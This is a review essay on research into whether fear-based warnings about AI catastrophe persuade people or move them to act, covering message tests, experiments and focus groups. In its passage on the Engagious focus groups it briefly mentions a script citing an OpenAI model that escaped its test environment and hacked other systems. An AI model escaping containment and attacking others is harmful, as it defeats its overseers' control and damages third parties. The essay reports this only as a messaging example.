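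*Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* applies the model's two steps to drivers. A driver who sees a warning about texting first judges how bad a crash would be and how likely she is to have one. If the threat seems slight, she ignores the message. If it seems serious, she considers whether she could stop texting and whether stopping would keep her safe. This judgement is her perceived efficacy, the belief that a proposed response would work and that one can help bring it about. If her perceived efficacy is high, she puts the phone away. If it is low, she stays frightened and tries to reduce the fear instead of the danger, perhaps by telling herself that she is good at texting while driving.

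The model suggests that a warning about extinction from AI will lead to denial, avoidance or resignation if it offers no remedy. But no member of the public can make AI safe alone, whereas the driver can put her phone away without anyone's help. A reader of an existential risk message has to believe that some policy would work, that governments might adopt it, and that her signature or letter would help. It isn't obvious that a model built for seat belts and vaccines applies in the same way to political action.

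The model is also easy to defend against results that seem to contradict it. If a frightening message with no remedy moves people to act, a defender can say that they must already have felt capable of acting. Only studies that measure or vary efficacy separately can rule out this explanation.

Reviews of the evidence partly support the model. A 2000 meta-analysis by Witte and Allen, as summarised in *From Emotion to Expression* (2026), found that strong fear appeals with clear solutions change attitudes and behaviour more than weak or unclear messages do, and that too much fear with no way of coping can backfire. In *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013) combined experiments on threatening messages for drivers and found a large effect on reported fear (r = 0.64).

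*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running and unresolved argument among researchers about whether the fear does any good. It reports that public bodies disagree too, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals and the Drug Free Action Alliance opposes them. Critics say that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases.

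Researchers rarely measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds generally favourable effects on attitudes, intentions and information seeking. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, health information about tetanus led to the same uptake with or without a fear appeal.

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* bases the conclusion in its title on 30 meta-analyses. The data include Witte and Allen's comparisons of messages that depict high and low efficacy. Adding a well-chosen paragraph about solutions to a warning therefore probably won't greatly change how people respond.

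### An Oxford experiment with fear and hope

Johanna Roniger tested fear appeals about AI catastrophe for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

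The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hope one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of people who read the fear article rated existential risk a 7, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it a 1. The effect might have been larger if readers hadn't found the fear article less credible.

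The fear article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and their effects didn't differ significantly. Average support for the agency was highest with the hope article, which Roniger attributes partly to the article's credibility and to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work. Fear was associated with more support for regulation, so the hope article didn't increase support by keeping readers calm.

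Readers of the fear article and of the hope article were both slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. Neither group seemed resigned, although on a simple reading of Witte's model, people who had read only about the danger should have wanted to avoid the subject.

These results may still be consistent with the model, though. Readers learn from survey questions about a pause or a new agency that something could be done, even if the article didn't say so. The result for regulation fits the model fairly well, since confidence in the remedy seemed to matter there. All of these answers are also opinions or intentions, which people can report without acting on them.

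Roniger wrote only one article for each emotional tone, so it is difficult to attribute the results to fear or hope itself. The hope article contained different facts from the fear article, and may also have differed in clarity or plausibility. Roniger agrees that there were "most certainly other differences" and asked readers what they had felt, partly to separate emotion from those differences. Their answers are of limited help because Roniger could randomise only which article people read, not how frightened they became, and people who are easily frightened by an article may have favoured a pause anyway. Several articles of each kind would have made a much better test.

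Roniger acknowledges other weaknesses, including testing too many things without firm hypotheses and having trouble choosing the statistical analysis. The risk results seem the most trustworthy because they were similar across several questions. The explanations based on credibility and efficacy are better treated as ideas for other researchers to test.

### From opinions to signatures

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, on messages about automation and jobs rather than extinction. It included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. They could then choose one of three petitions to sign on Change.org, each matching one of the statements.

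The pessimistic statement increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered that willingness by 3 and 3.5 points respectively. Only these two statements support the claim in the paper's subtitle that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. Even the pessimistic politician promised policies to protect workers, so some readers may have felt that somebody was already dealing with the problem.

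Across the whole sample, almost 43% of participants said that they would sign a petition, but about 3% did. Inconvenience probably explains some of the gap, because the link appeared only at the end of the survey and led to another website. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the pessimistic statement produced more signatures than the others. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effect on demand for intervention had disappeared.

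Warnings about extinction might do better than warnings about jobs, although *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that they won't build the public movement campaigners want. An experiment with parents gives another reason to expect a gap between opinion and action. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, some of the 993 respondents were told that unrestricted AI use harms children's quantitative skills in the long run. Many changed their minds, and support for collective restrictions increased, but their demand for AI tools for their own children hardly changed. A parent may reasonably think that holding back one child achieves little while others keep using AI. Someone who wants AI development to slow down is in a similar position, but no private choice of hers would make any difference, so she has to persuade other people or do nothing.

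## Message tests, audience studies and evidence on action

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors, argues from a test of 18 messages that campaigners seeking public action on AI risk should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. The four work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously and want public pressure for stronger AI policy, so they have no obvious motive to make extinction messages look bad. But the Seismic Foundation had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in its own surveys, so a good result for those themes supports its strategy.

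### Ranking the messages

The test took place online on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 1,063 Americans. It covered three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

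This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, which separate rating scales don't. A simple way to score a message is

score = ("most compelling" picks − "least compelling" picks) / number of appearances.

A message would score +1 if people always picked it as the best in its set of four, and −1 if they always picked it as the worst.

Messages about jobs and children scored highest. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

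These scores are only relative. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", which cancel out, so the average score is about zero however good or bad the messages are. Even if all 18 messages would persuade many people to sign a petition, people might pick the existential ones as least compelling nearly every time because they were slightly weaker than the rest. If none of the 18 would persuade anybody, some theme would still come first. The test also had no control group that saw no messages, so it can't show whether existential messages have any effect, let alone a harmful one. Trippenbach and colleagues go beyond these data when they say that building a popular movement around catastrophic risk is likely to be "difficult, or even counterproductive".

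Picking a message as compelling is also very different from acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme may therefore not be the one that gets the most people to write to a politician.

Three messages is also a small sample for a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that removing it raises the theme's average to zero. Different wording might have helped existential risk too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

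### Do reminders of death put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction warnings might fail. People underestimate exponential growth, so accounts of rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. They have trouble engaging with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They also avoid thinking about death.

The claim about death rests on terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from the knowledge that they will die by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then make them defensive, so they dismiss the message. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

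A large replication did not reproduce one of the findings that support the theory. In a 1994 study, Americans who had reflected on their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes an attempt to repeat this study with more than 2,200 people at 21 American laboratories. About half of the laboratories used a procedure developed with advice from the original researchers, and the others designed their own. Neither group found the effect. The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). At least one of the original researchers had objected to the timing, because the laboratories collected their data in the months around Donald Trump's election in 2016.

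*Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, by Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, recounts a reply in which Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski argued that the registered plan required at least 40 people per condition at each laboratory. The reply reported a significant effect when only the studies that met this requirement were kept. Hoogeveen and colleagues then reanalysed the data using 45 different rules for which participants to include. The evidence counted against the effect under 43 of the rules and weakly in favour under two. With 2,211 people included, the data were about ten times more probable if there was no effect than if every laboratory had the same positive effect. The selections used in the reply kept between 225 and 699 people and barely favoured either conclusion, so the reply provides little evidence for an effect, though it doesn't rule one out.

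In *Registered Replication Report*, 22 laboratories in 11 countries tested 3,447 people and confirmed that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind. But people can have these thoughts without becoming defensive.

Even if the 1994 result had held up, it would not explain the message ranking very well. Messages about children did well, but people in the focus groups kept mentioning news stories connecting teenagers' suicides with AI chatbots, and those stories are also about death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about existential risk. A better explanation seems to be that people find it hard to relate an AI takeover to their own lives, while a parent can easily imagine losing a child, but this is also untested.

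### Audiences before and after a warning

People seemed more receptive to an extinction warning in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the survey at a Harvard book talk. The speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. He also wrote the study with Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who moderated the event. Soares therefore had an interest in persuading the audience and showing that he had succeeded.

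About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. Newcomers moved the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

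The audience was unusual in that 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them were sceptics who left early or lost interest, the reported rise could be too large. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that, with no control group, social pressure could also explain part of the rise.

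Kestin and Soares did not ask about emotions or action. In their risk question, they told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so a higher answer could come from someone determined to impede them or from someone who has given up. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. This is slight evidence against resignation, but people can think something should be a priority without expecting it to become one.

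Earlier tests by the Existential Risk Observatory, which advocates reducing existential risks and raising public awareness of them, had similar results. In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis reported on 500 Americans and Dutch people who had read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In a follow-up that April, 350 Americans also rated their concern from 0 to 10, and the average rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the article or video. The largest rise in estimated risk, 11 percentage points, followed a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for AI development to be shut down, so a stark message didn't immediately make people dismiss the risk. Like the Harvard study, these tests had no control group and didn't record what anyone did later.

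More recent work with focus groups suggests a way to combine the two kinds of message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises sessions in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people show their reactions by turning a dial as they listen. Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing emerging problems, then future catastrophe, and ending with specific regulations.

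In the first round, the script backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. These persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Catastrophe then seemed much more plausible to the groups, and many people were horrified. If that result is right, existential risk may have ranked low in October 2025 partly for lack of real incidents to cite.

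However, the evidence for the recommended order is thin. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or compare this order with any other, and the second script differed from the first in other ways, such as including an acknowledgement that the risk sounded like science fiction. Engagious doesn't name a client either, but it was clearly looking for arguments in favour of AI regulation. The project's most useful finding about action may be that people in the first round supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Some liberals in the second round doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government could enforce them, and campaigners can't remove these doubts about efficacy by making the threat more vivid.

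### What people do after a frightening message

Researchers on climate change have measured behaviour on a much larger scale. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 short interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Afterwards, participants reported their beliefs, their support for policies and whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. They could then complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers had a tree planted for each page.

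The frightening message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, but it appeared to reduce the number of trees people earned. None of the 11 interventions increased tree planting. The frightening message also seemed to lower support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change.

The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took the longest, so people may simply have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the other interventions appeared to increase tree planting, though some of the negative effects remained. They also raise the possibility that people felt planting trees was futile against such an enormous problem, but they didn't test that explanation.

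This comparison applies only partly to AI. It shows that a single message can increase an easy action and reduce one that takes more effort, so an experimenter who measures only willingness to share a warning about AI could misjudge its effect on harder actions. The size and direction of the effects may well differ for AI. Most people in the climate study already believed in the threat, and the task let them do a little good on their own, which someone worried about AI can't easily do.

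Stronger feelings don't reliably lead to action either. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave American parents either a factual climate report or an emotional letter written by AI in the voice of a person in 2050, in some cases the parent's own child. The letters increased concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations from a 50-cent bonus. They also made good climate outcomes seem less likely, which might discourage people from acting. The analysis covered only the 1,654 parents who had read both futures described to them, and fewer of these were in the letter groups than in the report group, so the groups may have differed in ways that randomisation would normally prevent.

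### Persuading people to sign

A short conversation with an AI can get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, including ones on nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People in the control group talked to an AI about something non-political. The persuasive conversations increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates.

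None of the petitions was about AI risk, but one concerned another possible global catastrophe, and in the first study the effects were fairly consistent across the eight topics. A catastrophic topic therefore need not keep people from acting. However, participants were paid and the conversations lasted about seven minutes, which is more attention than a campaigner can count on.

Across AI models and persuasion strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how far a conversation changed people's opinions and how many signatures it produced. They compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one study and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. But in both studies, filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, yet no better than other approaches at producing signatures. In the second study, it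 produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies. A strategy that relied on emotion and another that stressed the difference a signature could make also increased signing.

The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. So an existential risk message that most of the public finds unconvincing could still move a worried minority to act, and a movement may need only a minority. Trippenbach and colleagues note that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community. They regard those people as unusual, but a ranking by the general public can't show how many others are like them.

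### Powerlessness and resignation

Very few studies have measured helplessness or fatalism about AI risk, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether extinction warnings lead people to resign themselves or to protest. Research on AI and "learned helplessness" is often about something other than AI risk. *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education*, for example, concerns students who rely on AI so much that they come to feel their own efforts don't matter.

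For *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people whether AI made them feel powerless, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The average was 1.98, so most people can't have felt very powerless. People who saw AI as a greater threat to society tended to feel more powerless, with a correlation of 0.66. Awareness of the threat might lead to resignation, but the correlation could also arise because people who feel powerless find AI more threatening, or because gloomy people give high answers to both questions. Feeling powerless also isn't the same as giving up, since some people join a campaign because they can do so little alone.

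People can also become resigned without hearing anything about extinction. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often described AI development as unavoidable. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that the genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", though he knew that some experts wanted one. The study attributes his view to a belief that technology is inevitable, but he may just have been making a realistic forecast about Congress. He hadn't given up on AI policy in general, since in 2023 he proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop the most advanced models.
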